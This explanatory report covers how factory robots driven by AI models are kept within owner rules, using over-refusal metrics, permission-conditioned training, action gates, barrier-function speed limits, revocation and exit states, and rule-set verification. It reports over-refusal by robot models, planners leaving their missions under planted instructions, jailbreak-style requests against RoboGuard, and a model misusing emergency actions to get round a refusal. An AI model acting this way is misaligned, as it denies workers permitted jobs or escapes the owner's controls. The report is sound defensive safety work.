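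Suppose the robot gets 200 permitted requests. It completes 160, refuses 30, and drops the can in the other 10. Its success rate is 80 percent, and its over-refusal rate is 30/200, or 15 percent. The team should report the over-refusal rate alongside the share of forbidden requests on which the robot went in.

A robot that fails at a forbidden task can also look obedient, so Chen and colleagues record whether it approaches the object, reaches the point just before harm, and completes the action. A robot that enters the store at 21:50 and drops the can has still broken the rule.

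If a robot waits because its camera is blocked and it can't tell whether the store is empty, that shouldn't count as over-refusal, even if the store turns out to have been empty. Counting it would train the robot to guess.

The team can set a separate limit on over-refusal, for example at most 2 percent of permitted requests. Training would then discourage needless refusals as well as violations. If the model can't meet both limits, the team finds out before the robot reaches the factory floor.

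### When the owner changes the hours

If the owner moves the store's opening time from 22:00 to 23:00, a robot whose model learned "22:00" during training will enter an hour too early until somebody retrains the model. If the new time is 20:00, the robot will refuse permitted work for two hours every evening. A change of supervisor at the parts cage causes the same problem.

General caution won't teach a robot model permissions that change with place, time and people. When Zhang and colleagues measured five kinds of undesirable behaviour that they hadn't trained against, such as hitting walls and knocking things over, their model's cost for these behaviours was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for a model trained on success alone. Learning to avoid one kind of collision probably helps a model avoid another, but it doesn't teach the model when the solvent store opens.

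The alternative is to give the model the current rules as input and train it to apply them. Adding the rules to a VLA's prompt isn't enough. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot models and found that prompts written for the specific hazard lowered the share of tasks the models completed safely. With those prompts, 73 percent of the successful runs still contained a violation. The training examples should therefore vary the rules as well as the context. For example, at 21:00, the robot should enter if the supplied opening time is 20:00 and wait if it is 22:00.

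The closest evidence for training of this kind comes from databases. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions only when the user had access to the necessary data. The models received the user's permissions with each question. Training balanced correct refusals and useful answers better than prompting or a separate checking model did. All the approaches became less reliable as the permissions grew longer and more complex.

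A robot should therefore get only the rules that matter for the current job. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) stores written rules outside the planning model and uses a second model to select the relevant ones. The second model can miss a rule the robot needs, so the system also updates that model while the robot is in use, after a reviewer has checked the feedback. Such updates would make it harder to argue that a robot isn't "self-evolving" under the EU Machinery Regulation, which also forbids learning that changes safety rules in a hazardous way.

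For the factory, it makes sense to train general habits into the model's weights, such as checking the time before setting off, waiting when a sensor reading is uncertain and offering the can on the trolley. The opening hours and the supervisor's identity should stay in the rule set, which supplies them to the model for each job. When the hours change, the team should rerun the tests around the old and new times, because a model trained mostly on examples with 22:00 may keep using that time.

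## Checking every action before the robot moves

Even a well-trained model will sometimes try to send the robot into the solvent store at the wrong hour. A *gate* is a component outside the model that checks each action the model proposes and blocks those the rules don't permit. The model can still plan badly, but the robot carries out only the actions that pass the gate.

Checking each action before a robot moves is an older idea than robot foundation models. Haas and colleagues designed their one-time tickets for factory robots whose parts all share one network, so an attacker could send a command straight to the gripper. They therefore had the gripper's own controller check the ticket before the gripper moved. Every gate needs a similar safeguard, because it protects nothing if commands can reach the motors by another route.

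### One action from request to motor

At 22:20 the colleague has left the solvent store, and the robot still has to fetch a can of thinner for bench 4 by 23:30. The trip into the store goes through six steps:

1. The planning model calls the navigation tool, with "solvent store" as the destination and 1.0 metre per second as the speed.
2. A translator turns the call into a standard record. In the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, the record lists the type of action, the object, the start and end points, numbers such as speed, the tool, and where the information came from.
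3. The gate compares the record with the job. It confirms that the worker's order is genuine, still in force and meant for this robot, and that it covers a trip to the store.
4. The gate compares the record with the owner's rule and the current context. The time is between 22:00 and 06:00, and recent sensor readings establish that the room is empty.
5. A separate safety check confirms that the route and speed are safe.
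6. The gate sends the command to the wheel controller and logs the decision.

At 22:05 the same request would fail at the fourth step because somebody was in the room, and the wheels would get no command. The gate would return a reason such as "store occupied", so the planning model could offer the can on the trolley instead of trying the door again.

The translator has to handle tool calls that different models may write as structured data, program code or ordinary sentences. Chepuri and Srivastava require it to reject or ask about anything ambiguous. If it replaced an unknown object with the nearest one, or took a destination from a sign, the robot would carry out a different action from the one the gate approved.

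### Three places to check

A factory can check the plan, the movement commands and the final signals to the motors. Each check has different information to work with.

| Place | Information available | Rules it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Destination, object, order of steps, who asked | Opening hours, named supervisor, video recording | The exact path of the arm, and changes after the check |
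| Movement command | Position, direction, speed, distance to a boundary | Zone edges, speed in the aisle | Who ordered the job and why |
| Safety-rated controller | Scanner signals, wheel and joint speeds | Slowing and stopping near people | The task, the hour and anyone's identity |

A plan check can detect that the robot is due to enter the solvent store at 21:50, but not that its elbow will swing through the open doorway while it waits outside. A movement check can prevent that swing. The safety-rated controller would allow both the entry and the swing as long as nobody was close.

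Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that collision-prevention systems must be fail-safe and independent of the AI. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *robot safety is a survival skill not a perk*, so he has a commercial interest in warehouse robots. Still, his advice matches usual engineering practice, and it also applies to a gate that checks each action before the robot moves. The gate should be able to add restrictions on top of the certified speed and stopping functions, but never switch them off.

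VLAs make the movement check more important. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a gate that approves named skills such as "grasp object", each with a list of the permissions it needs. They acknowledge that this doesn't fit a model that turns images straight into continuous movement, because there is no named skill to approve. A gate for such a model has to limit where the robot's hand goes and how fast it moves. When a planning model calls the VLA as a tool, the factory can check the call first and then the movements.

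### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A common way to check movements is a *control barrier function*, a technique whose theory and uses *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out. For a robot approaching a boundary, the simplest version is:

v ≤ α × d

Here v is the robot's speed towards the boundary, d the distance left and α a constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, and at 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. A robot that always moves at the limit covers the same fraction of the remaining distance each second:

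d(t) = d₀ × e^(−αt)

The robot's distance from the line shrinks but never reaches zero. Starting 1.0 metre away, the robot takes about 2.3 seconds to get within 0.1 metres.

A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it then has to brake harder. A robot that follows the limit must decelerate at α × v. At 1.0 metre per second, that is 1.0 metre per second squared if α is 1, and 5.0 if α is 5. The robot in the earlier separation example can brake at only 3.3 metres per second squared, so its α should be no higher than 3.3.

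The check also has to run often. If checks are T seconds apart, a robot moving at the speed limit travels α × d × T between them, so α × T must stay below 1 to keep it from crossing the boundary. With α at 1 and ten checks per second, the robot covers a tenth of the remaining distance between checks. If the check ran only every five seconds, as some planning models check their progress, a robot half a metre from the solvent store could travel 2.5 metres before the next check, ending up two metres inside.

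On the factory floor, the software could put a boundary across the store's doorway and remove it when entry is permitted. The robot's calculated distance from the boundary should allow for position error. If that distance is half a metre and the model outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second towards the boundary, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 and leaves sideways movement unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters as fast and minimally invasive, and cites work that applies them to movements generated by VLA models to prevent collisions.

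Some limits, such as "keep the can upright", are hard to express as a distance. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a trained network checks whether a proposed movement satisfies a constraint written in ordinary language. If the movement doesn't, a second network trained for safety takes over the controls. This could help with such limits, but the first network can be wrong, so it is a poor substitute for a measured boundary at the store.

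Learned filters can also block useful work. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot without a filter spills the contents of an open bag as it lifts it. One type of filter prevents the spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag.

### A signed mission and two checks

Chepuri and Srivastava propose AuthGuard-R, a system in which a robot's authority comes from a signed mission. Software turns the operator's request into a structured list, the operator confirms it, and a cryptographic signature makes any later change detectable. For the thinner job, the list would name the robot, the can, the store, bench 4, a speed limit and the 23:30 deadline.

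The gate also records where each value in a proposed action came from, because a model's input can mix a genuine order, a sign on the wall and the model's own notes. As with the hospital notice, untrusted text can't change the mission, so a new destination requires a new signature.

For an action to go ahead, both checks must pass:

execute(s, a, t) = authorized(s, a, t) ∧ safe(s, a)

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested this with eleven physically safe actions that were outside the mission and seven permitted actions. The safety check alone allowed all eighteen. When they added the authorization check, the system rejected only the eleven outside the mission.

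The AuthGuard-R evaluation ran 240 trials with planted instructions, using two language models as planners. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its mission in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected the actions in all 109 of those departures. The trials used no simulator or robot, so they didn't test whether a gate would work on a moving robot with late sensor readings in a changing room.

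The 109 rejections also fall into only five kinds, such as a wrong destination or a wrong object, and a fixed rule that rejects a wrong destination once will do so every time. The result is good evidence that the software compares those details correctly, but much weaker evidence about how often it wrongly blocks permitted actions, because the test included only seven of them. A gate that wrongly blocked a third of permitted actions would still pass all seven about 6 percent of the time.

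Early on, the gate wrongly let a robot return to its base because nobody had written into the mission that it could do so only when its battery was low. Once the researchers added this condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### RoboGuard and SafeGate

In AuthGuard-R, people confirm the limits in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which starts from general rules such as "do not harm anyone" and works out what they mean in a particular building. A language model reads the rules and the robot's map but never receives the user's request. It writes restrictions, such as "never go to region 4", in *temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on the order of events. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan step by step and replaces it if it breaks a restriction.

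Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against requests designed to get past a planner's safety training. For the most effective requests, RoboGuard cut the share of attempts that led to unsafe plans from 92.3 to 2.3 percent. The share was 5.2 percent when the attacker had full access to RoboGuard's internal state. All ten safe tasks still went ahead. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

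The remaining failures happened when the language model wrote the wrong restriction, for example by failing to treat a hammer as a possible weapon. In one set of tests, the failure rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent when the model wrote restrictions without reasoning first. The factory could avoid much of this risk because its rules already specify the hours and zones, and ordinary software can translate them into restrictions.

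RoboGuard's handling of people would need to change for the solvent store. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard imposed no restriction until the robot found somebody. That works for a rule against driving into people, but at the store RoboGuard would treat an unchecked room as empty.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which can authorize a command, reject it or ask a person for more information. A language model first lists the possible hazards and any missing facts. Fixed rules then determine the outcome, so the model can't approve a command if it has reported an unresolved critical fact about it.

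Each authorized command gets a contract with conditions to check while the robot works. For the solvent store, the contract could require that the robot enter only during permitted hours and that the room stay free of people throughout. If a condition fails, the robot halts, and the planner can't override this.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other methods on 230 commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. SELP, like RoboGuard, checks plans against formal restrictions.

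| Method | Unsafe commands authorized (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

RoboGuard's result is much worse here than in its own tests, but the tests covered different hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues used seven kinds of harmful behaviour that their general rules mostly covered. Obi and colleagues included dangers that break no stated rule, such as bringing someone a bottle whose contents are unknown. They also wrote both SafeGate's library of hazards and the test, which may have favoured their system. These results show owners that a gate can do very well on the hazards its designers had in mind and fail on others.

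SafeGate did less well when a command was ambiguous, asking for more information in only 28 percent of those cases. The results from its real-robot trials are descriptive and include no success rates.

A plan that passes at 22:20 may be forbidden by 22:21, so checking it once isn't enough. In simulation, Qin and colleagues' gate blocked 490 of 507 unauthorized actions before they started. Two simpler gates with the same initial checks did equally well, but detected none of the violations that arose during an action. The system detected 61 percent of these when it monitored the action throughout.

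The monitor detected only 25 percent of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because that check was switched off in settings where the designers didn't expect people. The researchers also set the monitor's sensitivity themselves, and at the highest setting it detected 96 percent of all violations. These figures show why a gate should keep checking, but we can't use them to predict how often a real camera would miss someone in the solvent store.

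### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorized action through the gate. An action is unauthorized if nobody signed its mission or if the signed mission doesn't allow it. In the first case, the attacker must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same digital fingerprint, and modern cryptography makes both extremely unlikely. In the second, the gate blocks the action because it compares every action with the mission, which they assume it does correctly.

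The proof extends to a whole job because each action must pass both the safety and authorization checks in the state left by the previous action. If every action passes, the whole sequence is safe and authorized.

Three assumptions matter most on the factory floor. The mission must be correct, since the gate will enforce a delivery to bench 14 if the worker confirms "14" by mistake. The robot's location must be correct, or the gate may approve a movement as if the robot were in the aisle when it is in the store. The standard record must match what the motors do. If the translator records "open cupboard" for a command that opens the parts cage, the gate will get the wrong answer even if its comparison is correct.

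Similarly, RoboGuard's proof guarantees only that the final plan obeys the restrictions the language model wrote, which can be wrong. Such proofs are still useful because they narrow down where someone has to look for errors. After a wrong entry into the store, an engineer could examine the mission, sensor readings and translation before suspecting the cryptography.

### Delay, failing closed and false blocks

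Simple comparisons are fast. Qin and colleagues measured less than a microsecond for their initial checks, and they estimate that messages between parts of a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. A robot moving at 1.0 metre per second travels half a millimetre in 500 microseconds. RoboGuard must call a language model for each check, so it is better suited to approving a plan than to stopping an arm.

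Security hardware can also be slow, so Haas and colleagues verify only a random share of the commands that look plausible. A false order to fetch solvent at 22:30 would look plausible, so the system could let it through unverified. For a small rule set, it would be better to verify the signed mission once, store the result securely and check the time, place and people before every action.

Chepuri and Srivastava recommend reporting the slowest responses as well as the average. A gate that usually responds in a millisecond but occasionally takes two seconds could leave the robot acting on an outdated reading.

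A gate *fails closed* if it permits nothing when it breaks down or lacks information. If the gate's software crashes at 22:20, the wheel controller must not fall back on the model's raw commands. An expired order, a broken camera or an error in the rule set should also block the action. The drawback is that one faulty computer can stop all the robot's work. Qin and colleagues warn that stopping can itself cause harm when an operation can't wait, so designers usually approve a few emergency actions in advance.

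False blocks are a more ordinary problem. SafeGate blocked 6 of 83 safe commands, about 7 percent. At that rate, a robot with 500 permitted jobs a day would have about 36 blocked. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. If jobs need 20 approvals each, and every approval has an independent 1 percent chance of a false block, about 18 percent of the jobs will have at least one false block.

Giving a specific reason for each refusal makes false blocks easier to deal with, since a worker who sees "camera blocked" rather than "action denied" knows what to fix. The owner should also count false blocks for each rule to find out which rules need better sensors.

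### Gates or trained compliance

Wei and Xiong argue for controlling AI agents through authorization rather than alignment, the effort to make a model's own behaviour match what people want. They cite research suggesting that agents may always be vulnerable to planted instructions. The AuthGuard-R trials give their argument some support, because the two planners left their missions at very different rates while the gate applied the same test to both.

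The main difficulty is that a gate catches a violation only if somebody has written the rule and the sensors have established the relevant facts. Obi and colleagues make this criticism of systems that check plans against fixed constraints. The missing battery condition in AuthGuard-R and the unwritten rule about the fire exit are both examples. A gate also can't make the robot do something useful. It could block the robot from opening the cage, but it couldn't make the robot detect that the door had failed to latch.

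Training the model to comply helps with both problems, and it reduces the number of forbidden actions that reach the gate. Suppose the gate misses 17 of every 507 forbidden actions, as in the simulation by Qin and colleagues. If the model proposes 100 forbidden actions a day, more than three will get through on average. If training cuts that to five a day, one will get through about every six days, provided the gate misses the same share of them.

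The factory should rely on the gate rather than training for the owner's four rules, because a gate can apply them the same way every time. It should rely on training for the judgements nobody has written down.

Neither helps much when both depend on the same wrong reading, such as a camera image that misses the worker behind the drums.

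## Ending a permission while the robot is in the middle of an action

At 05:57 the factory robot is still in the solvent store, holding an open can of solvent, because filling the can took longer than planned. Its permission to be there ends at 06:00. The gate can block every command after that, but the robot would then be left holding the open can in a room it is no longer allowed to be in.

*Revocation* means ending a permission before the robot has finished the action that uses it. Software can often handle this by cancelling the action. If a bank transfer fails halfway, the database restores both balances, because it treats the transfer as *atomic*, something that happens completely or not at all. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions aren't atomic and that stopping one midway can create risks of its own. For example, a robot arm that has spilled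 solvent can't put it back in the can by reversing its movements.

Some permissions are harder to end mid-action than others. When someone walks into the break room, the robot can stop recording almost at once. In the aisle, a robot driving at 1.0 metre per second travels about 0.2 metres while slowing to 0.5, so it has to start slowing before a person is within three metres. Permission to open the parts cage is harder to end. If the supervisor leaves while the door is half open and the robot freezes, the cage is left open and unattended, which is what the owner wanted to prevent. But the rule set only covers opening the door, so under default denial the robot is not allowed to close it.

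### Withdrawn authority, faults and hazards

A robot can lose its permission while it is working properly and nobody is in danger. In that case, it usually has a few seconds or minutes to put things down and leave in an orderly way.

A fault is different because it may affect the parts the robot needs to end the action in an orderly way. If the gripper's motor is failing, carrying the can to a shelf could be worse than standing still. *Leveraging OS-Level Primitives for Robotic Action Management* (2025) describes software that brings a faulty robot arm to a safe state, then restarts it if the fault was a collision but not if it was excessive torque. In a shared workplace, the robot may have hit a person, so somebody should look before it moves again.

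A hazard is a situation that could injure someone. When one arises, the safety functions must slow or stop the robot immediately, whatever it is permitted to do. If a colleague walks into the store while the robot is working there, the permission ends and a hazard may begin at the same time. The safety functions should act first, and the robot can leave once the person is clear.

These events need different responses, because an emergency stop at 06:00 could spill the solvent, while an orderly exit is far too slow when somebody's hand is in the way of the cage door.

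*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots after deployment, leaves open whether ending a permission is a safety function, which would need a performance level (PL). Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the answer depends on whether failing to end the permission could put people at greater risk, and so on the owner's reason for the rule. Ending the permission probably protects people if the store closes to the robot at 06:00 because day staff start using it, but probably doesn't if the hours only make stock easier to count.

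### Three ways to stop

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, summarizes the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in whether the machine brakes under control and whether its motors keep their power.

| Category | What happens | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut motor power at once | The robot is balancing, or its gripper needs power to hold a load |
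| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then loses power | The same cases, a moment later; the robot may also block a doorway |
| 2 | The robot brakes under control and keeps power | The motor controls are faulty and could move the robot unexpectedly |

Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. *Physical AI* notes an exception for machines where keeping the power on prevents further hazards, provided they also monitor the standstill. For the open can, a gentle category 2 stop is probably best. A gripper held shut by a spring would make category 0 and 1 stops less risky, since it would keep its grip without power.

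None of the three gets the robot out of the solvent store, because a stop ends the movement and the robot has to move at 06:00.

Stops are harder to classify for balancing robots, which need their motors to stay upright. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid works beside a conveyor, and when someone crosses a light curtain, the safety system commands it to stand still and keep its balance. The paper tentatively compares this to category 1, but category 2 seems to fit better while the motors are holding the robot up. The stop also relies on uncertified balancing software.

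A humanoid robot may be unable to stop safely in the middle of a step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the robot in states from which a backup controller can still bring it to a stable posture. A trained network estimates whether the robot is in such a state, so the estimate can be wrong.

The best measurements of what happens when a robot loses permission while carrying a load come from a simulated 30-tonne excavator. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) withdrew permission to use a dumping site while the excavator was swinging a full bucket towards it or already emptying the bucket there. A system that checked permission only at the start let the excavator continue and drop up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site.

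The researchers then tried two ways of interrupting it. One froze the target position, so the controller tried to hold the machine where it was at that moment. During the swing, this made the machine overshoot, swing back by as much as 25 degrees and take up to 6.3 seconds to settle. The other moved the machine along a smooth braking path and curled the bucket to keep the soil in. The machine then settled within 2.1 seconds with almost no swing back, although the planned path carried it up to 33 degrees further before it stopped.

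Neither method dropped any soil on the site if the permission ended before dumping began. Once dumping had started, freezing dropped at most 0.24 cubic metres on the closed site, compared with 0.33 for the smooth stop. The right way to stop therefore depends on the stage of the action as well as the load.

The simulation also paused the excavator while the software calculated the smooth stop, which typically took 0.14 seconds. A real machine would keep moving during that time. The factory robot would travel 14 centimetres at full speed, which is a good reason to prepare its stops in advance.

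### Choosing an exit state for each stage

An *exit state* is the approved condition in which a robot must leave an action it is no longer allowed to continue. Gill-Lakhowal notes that a plant may already have some exit states in PackML or ISA-88, two models automation engineers use to describe what a machine is doing.

ISA-88 is a standard for batch processes, such as mixing chemicals, and PackML adapts its ideas to packaging machines. Both give a machine time to reach an orderly condition before it waits. A PackML machine that receives a hold command first enters a state called Holding, in which it finishes or unwinds its current movement, and then waits in Held. Suspending, Stopping and Aborting work in the same way:

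- **Held** is for a problem inside the machine, such as an empty glue tank.
- **Suspended** is for a problem outside it, such as a blocked conveyor further down the line.
- **Stopped** means that the machine must reset before it can start again.
- **Aborted** follows a serious problem, which somebody has to clear first.

A robot waiting outside the solvent store while a colleague stacks drums is much like a suspended machine. At 06:00 the robot should go through Stopping to Stopped, because the job can't continue until 22:00. If there is a hazard, it should go to Aborting.

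Neither model fits perfectly, because neither has a separate state for withdrawn authority. A suspended machine may also restart by itself when outside conditions return to normal. At the parts cage, the door could start moving as soon as the supervisor comes back, perhaps while someone's hand is on the frame.

Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that the existing exits cover every case. If a robot picks its own steps, they are likely to have gaps. An engineer can write a Holding routine for each known operation, but the robot might be interrupted in a situation the engineer didn't plan for, such as with the can in one hand and its lid in the other.

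For the solvent-store rule, the owner and a safety engineer could agree on exits like these:

| Stage | If the clock reaches 06:00 | If someone enters | Exit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the store | Don't enter | Don't enter | In the aisle, clear of the door |
| Inside, empty-handed | Drive out by the shortest clear route | Stop, then leave slowly once the way is clear | In the aisle, with the store door shut |
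| Inside, holding an open container | Set it on a spill tray, close it and drive out | Stop gently, keep it upright and ask the person to leave; then close it and drive out | Container closed on the tray, robot in the aisle |

A robot whose permission ends while it is in the doorway should back into the aisle, since stopping there would block the way out for anyone inside. If the robot can't set the container down, it should hold it upright with the motors powered and call for help.

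Haklidir's three levels of irreversibility can help the owner decide which stages need the most attention. The robot can easily back away from the door, but it can't undo a spill, so the stages with an open container need the most detailed exits.

Eide and Holt propose a general sequence for withdrawing authority. The robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down and brings its current action to a safe intermediate state. It then asks a qualified person to take over, and makes a controlled stop if nobody does in time. An immediate category 0 stop is for cases such as a collision or excessive force. Their main example is a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, where stopping halfway could hurt the patient.

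The sequence is untested and leaves the time limits to each site. "Safe intermediate state" is also too vague to leave to a robot's planning model, which might select bench 4 as the safest place for the can because the robot was already taking it there. Ordinary software should choose an exit from the approved list, and the gate should allow only the movements that lead to it.

### Starting only what the robot can finish

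The easiest revocation to handle is one that never happens. Before the robot enters the solvent store, the gate can check that the permission will last long enough:

latest entry = end of permission − longest likely visit − clock error

Suppose a visit usually takes five minutes, but one in a hundred takes more than eight, and the clock could be off by a minute. To leave by 06:00, the robot should go in no later than 05:51, which allows eight minutes for the visit and one for the clock error. If it went in at 05:51 every night, it would still risk running late three or four times a year.

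The robot should check its permission a second time before any step that is hard to interrupt. If opening, filling and closing a can takes three minutes and leaving takes one, the robot shouldn't open a can after 05:55, which again allows a minute for clock error.

Nobody can predict when a person will walk into the store, so that condition needs other precautions. A warning light on the door could tell people that the robot is inside. Before the robot touches the cage handle, it could ask the supervisor to stay for two minutes. The owner could also split that job into shorter steps.

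Short-lived permissions also limit the damage if a revocation message gets lost. In *AgenticJevNav* (2026), a navigation system, the permission for each movement lasts 12 seconds and each motor command lasts 0.25 seconds. Waiting for the network never extends the permission. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, that robot can travel only 7.5 centimetres on an old command before it has to brake. With the same command limit, the factory robot would travel 25 centimetres at full speed. It would also need its exit routines stored on board, or losing the network would leave it stranded in the store.

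Delayed commands must also be blocked. If permission to enter the store ends at 06:00, an order to enter sent at 05:59 and delayed in a queue must not take effect at 06:01. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) handles this in the software that decides which part of the system may move the robot. Once that software withdraws permission to move, out-of-date messages can't restore it. The software also doesn't wait for the language model, which takes 3 to 19 seconds per decision.

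Some visits will overrun anyway, so the owner needs a *grace period*. Extending the whole permission by three minutes would simply move closing time to 06:03, and the robot could use the extra time to fill another can. The grace period should be a separate permission that covers only leaving:

> From 06:00 to 06:03, a robot already in the store may set down and close what it is holding and drive out by the shortest clear route. It may not pick up or open anything.

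If the robot is still inside at 06:03, something has happened that the owner didn't plan for. It should stay still and call the shift lead, who can look at the room and order it out. A robot needs a similar permission to close the cage door after the supervisor leaves, as long as nobody is within reach of it.

### Emergency actions without a mission

Sometimes the robot has to act when it has no valid order. For these cases, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, each with its own narrow conditions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help.

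The conditions matter because a model could use these actions, like a break-glass rule, to get around a refusal. If it can declare an emergency itself, it can use "return to a safe position" as permission to drive across the building. The trip back to base that AuthGuard-R wrongly allowed was a mild example. The gate should therefore confirm the emergency from sensor readings, and the route should avoid closed zones unless the robot is already in one and needs to leave.

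The other actions also need limits. "Release force" should mean that the arm stops pushing but the gripper stays closed, so that the robot doesn't drop the can. Stopping is nearly always acceptable, but a robot that stops in front of the fire exit blocks it, and a false warning on a sign could keep it there all night. Calling for help is the least risky action, though staff will start ignoring a robot that calls every ten minutes. The owner should log every emergency action and investigate any that the robot uses often.

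### Who may restore authority

A permission shouldn't return just because one of its conditions is met again. *NAQD Env* (2026), a test for language agents, lets an agent resume a suspended action only when every cause of the suspension is gone. If a colleague enters the solvent store at 05:58 and leaves at 06:02, the room is empty again but the permitted hours have ended, so the robot must still stay out.

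*Physical AI* points out that the rest of a task may no longer be possible after the robot reaches a safe state. In the meantime, someone may have moved the can, or the worker may no longer want it. In the excavator tests, the machine needed a new authorization and a newly planned movement after the site reopened, and it then finished the job in all 96 interrupted runs.

Eide and Holt want authority to shrink automatically when a robot's behaviour drifts from what its certification covers, but to grow only after a person has reviewed the evidence. For a suspended robot, they propose a period in which people confirm its actions, then a supervised trial and an audit. A robot that has lost its authority entirely would also need a new certification. They warn that operators have a reason to hide problems if a suspension can never end.

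That process would make sense after the robot had driven into an occupied store, but it would be excessive every time somebody walked in to fetch a drum. After an ordinary lapse, the gate can issue a new permission itself once it has rechecked every condition and confirmed that the worker's order is still valid. At the cage, the returning supervisor should also confirm that the door may move.

Whoever resets the robot after a protective stop should check the area first. If the robot has broken a rule, the owner should decide when it may return to that kind of work. A remote supervisor's legal power to restart the machine doesn't include the right to renew the owner's permissions, and the planning model should have no way to renew them.

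## Testing and proving that the robot complies

The factory now has rules, sensors, a trained model, a gate and a list of approved exits. Before the robot works its first night shift, the owner needs evidence that these parts work together. Mathematical proof can supply some of that evidence, because it can cover every case the rules describe. The rest has to come from trials, which are limited to the situations someone tests.

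### Finding mistakes in the rule set

Mistakes in the rule set are the easiest to find because testers can look for them without a robot. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) lists the common ones. Rules can permit something they should forbid, or block something they should permit. Two rules can contradict each other, or the rules can fail to cover a request.

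Software can search for many of these. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a tool for Cedar, the company's language for access rules. The tool turns the rules into formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the owner asks whether the robot may ever enter the solvent store at noon, the solver either finds such a case or proves that none exists. The tool also flags permissions with contradictory conditions, so it would catch night hours written as "after 22:00 and before 06:00" on the same day.

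The factory's own rules contain a less obvious flaw. The robot has a general permission to leave any zone, but it is also supposed to stay still if it is in the solvent store when the grace period ends at 06:03. If the owner asks whether the robot may ever drive in the store after that without an order from the shift lead, the solver finds a case:

time = 06:04, place = solvent store, action = drive out, order from shift lead = none → permitted

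The general permission has no end time, so it cancels the 06:03 limit. The obvious repair is to exclude the solvent store from the general permission, but this creates a gap. If a colleague walks in at 23:00, the robot loses its permission to be there, and the grace period doesn't begin until 06:00. Under default denial, the robot would have to stay in the room with the colleague. The grace period should therefore start whenever the permission ends, for any reason:

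> For three minutes after its permission to be in the store ends, the robot may set down and close what it is holding and drive out by the shortest clear route.

A solver can check only the facts that the rules include. *AutoCedar* (2026) makes this limit explicit by fixing in advance the full set of requests that any comparison covers. The factory's rules include the robot's zone but not where its camera points, so no query would reveal that the robot may film the break room through an open door.

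The team also has to choose the right questions. It can test whether they are good enough by putting deliberate errors in the rules and seeing whether any answer changes. Hu and colleagues do this with two rules about university grades. Reversing the rule that lets teachers assign grades violated one of their three requirements, but reversing the rule that lets students receive grades violated none, so they added a fourth requirement.

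*Agenra* (2026) applied the same idea to software agents by making 67 deliberate changes to their rules. Five changes allowed too much, 22 blocked useful work and two did both. Most of the others made no difference to the results. Checking only for excess permissions would have missed 22 of the 29 harmful changes.

### Judging a recorded run

To check what the robot actually did, the team needs a version of each rule that software can apply to a recording. Temporal logic suits this because it can express order and timing. Rule 2 becomes two statements, one about entering the solvent store and one about staying there:

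G(entering → night ∧ empty)

G(inside → F≤180s(night ∧ empty))

G means "at every moment of the run", → means "only if" and ∧ means "and". F≤180s means "at some moment in the last 180 seconds". The robot may therefore enter only at night when nobody is inside. It may stay only if both conditions held within the last three minutes, which allows for the grace period.

A *monitor* is a program that evaluates such statements as a run unfolds or from a recording. Suppose a colleague walks in at 22:21 and stays:

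| Time | What happens | Entering | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:20:00 | The robot enters an empty store | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 22:21:00 | The colleague walks in | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 22:21:40 | The robot is closing the can | Satisfied | Satisfied, 40 seconds after the room was last empty |
| 22:24:05 | The robot is still inside | Satisfied | Violated, 185 seconds after the room was last empty |

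*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that runs monitors like these in nine robot simulators and test environments. The tool also computes a *robustness score*, which is positive when the robot satisfies a statement and negative when the robot violates it. The size of the score is the margin. If the robot passes someone in the aisle at 0.42, then 0.48, then 0.53 metres per second, its margins below the 0.5 limit are 0.08, 0.02 and −0.03. The score for the run is the lowest of these, −0.03. A run that scores 0.01 also deserves attention, because the robot only just complied.

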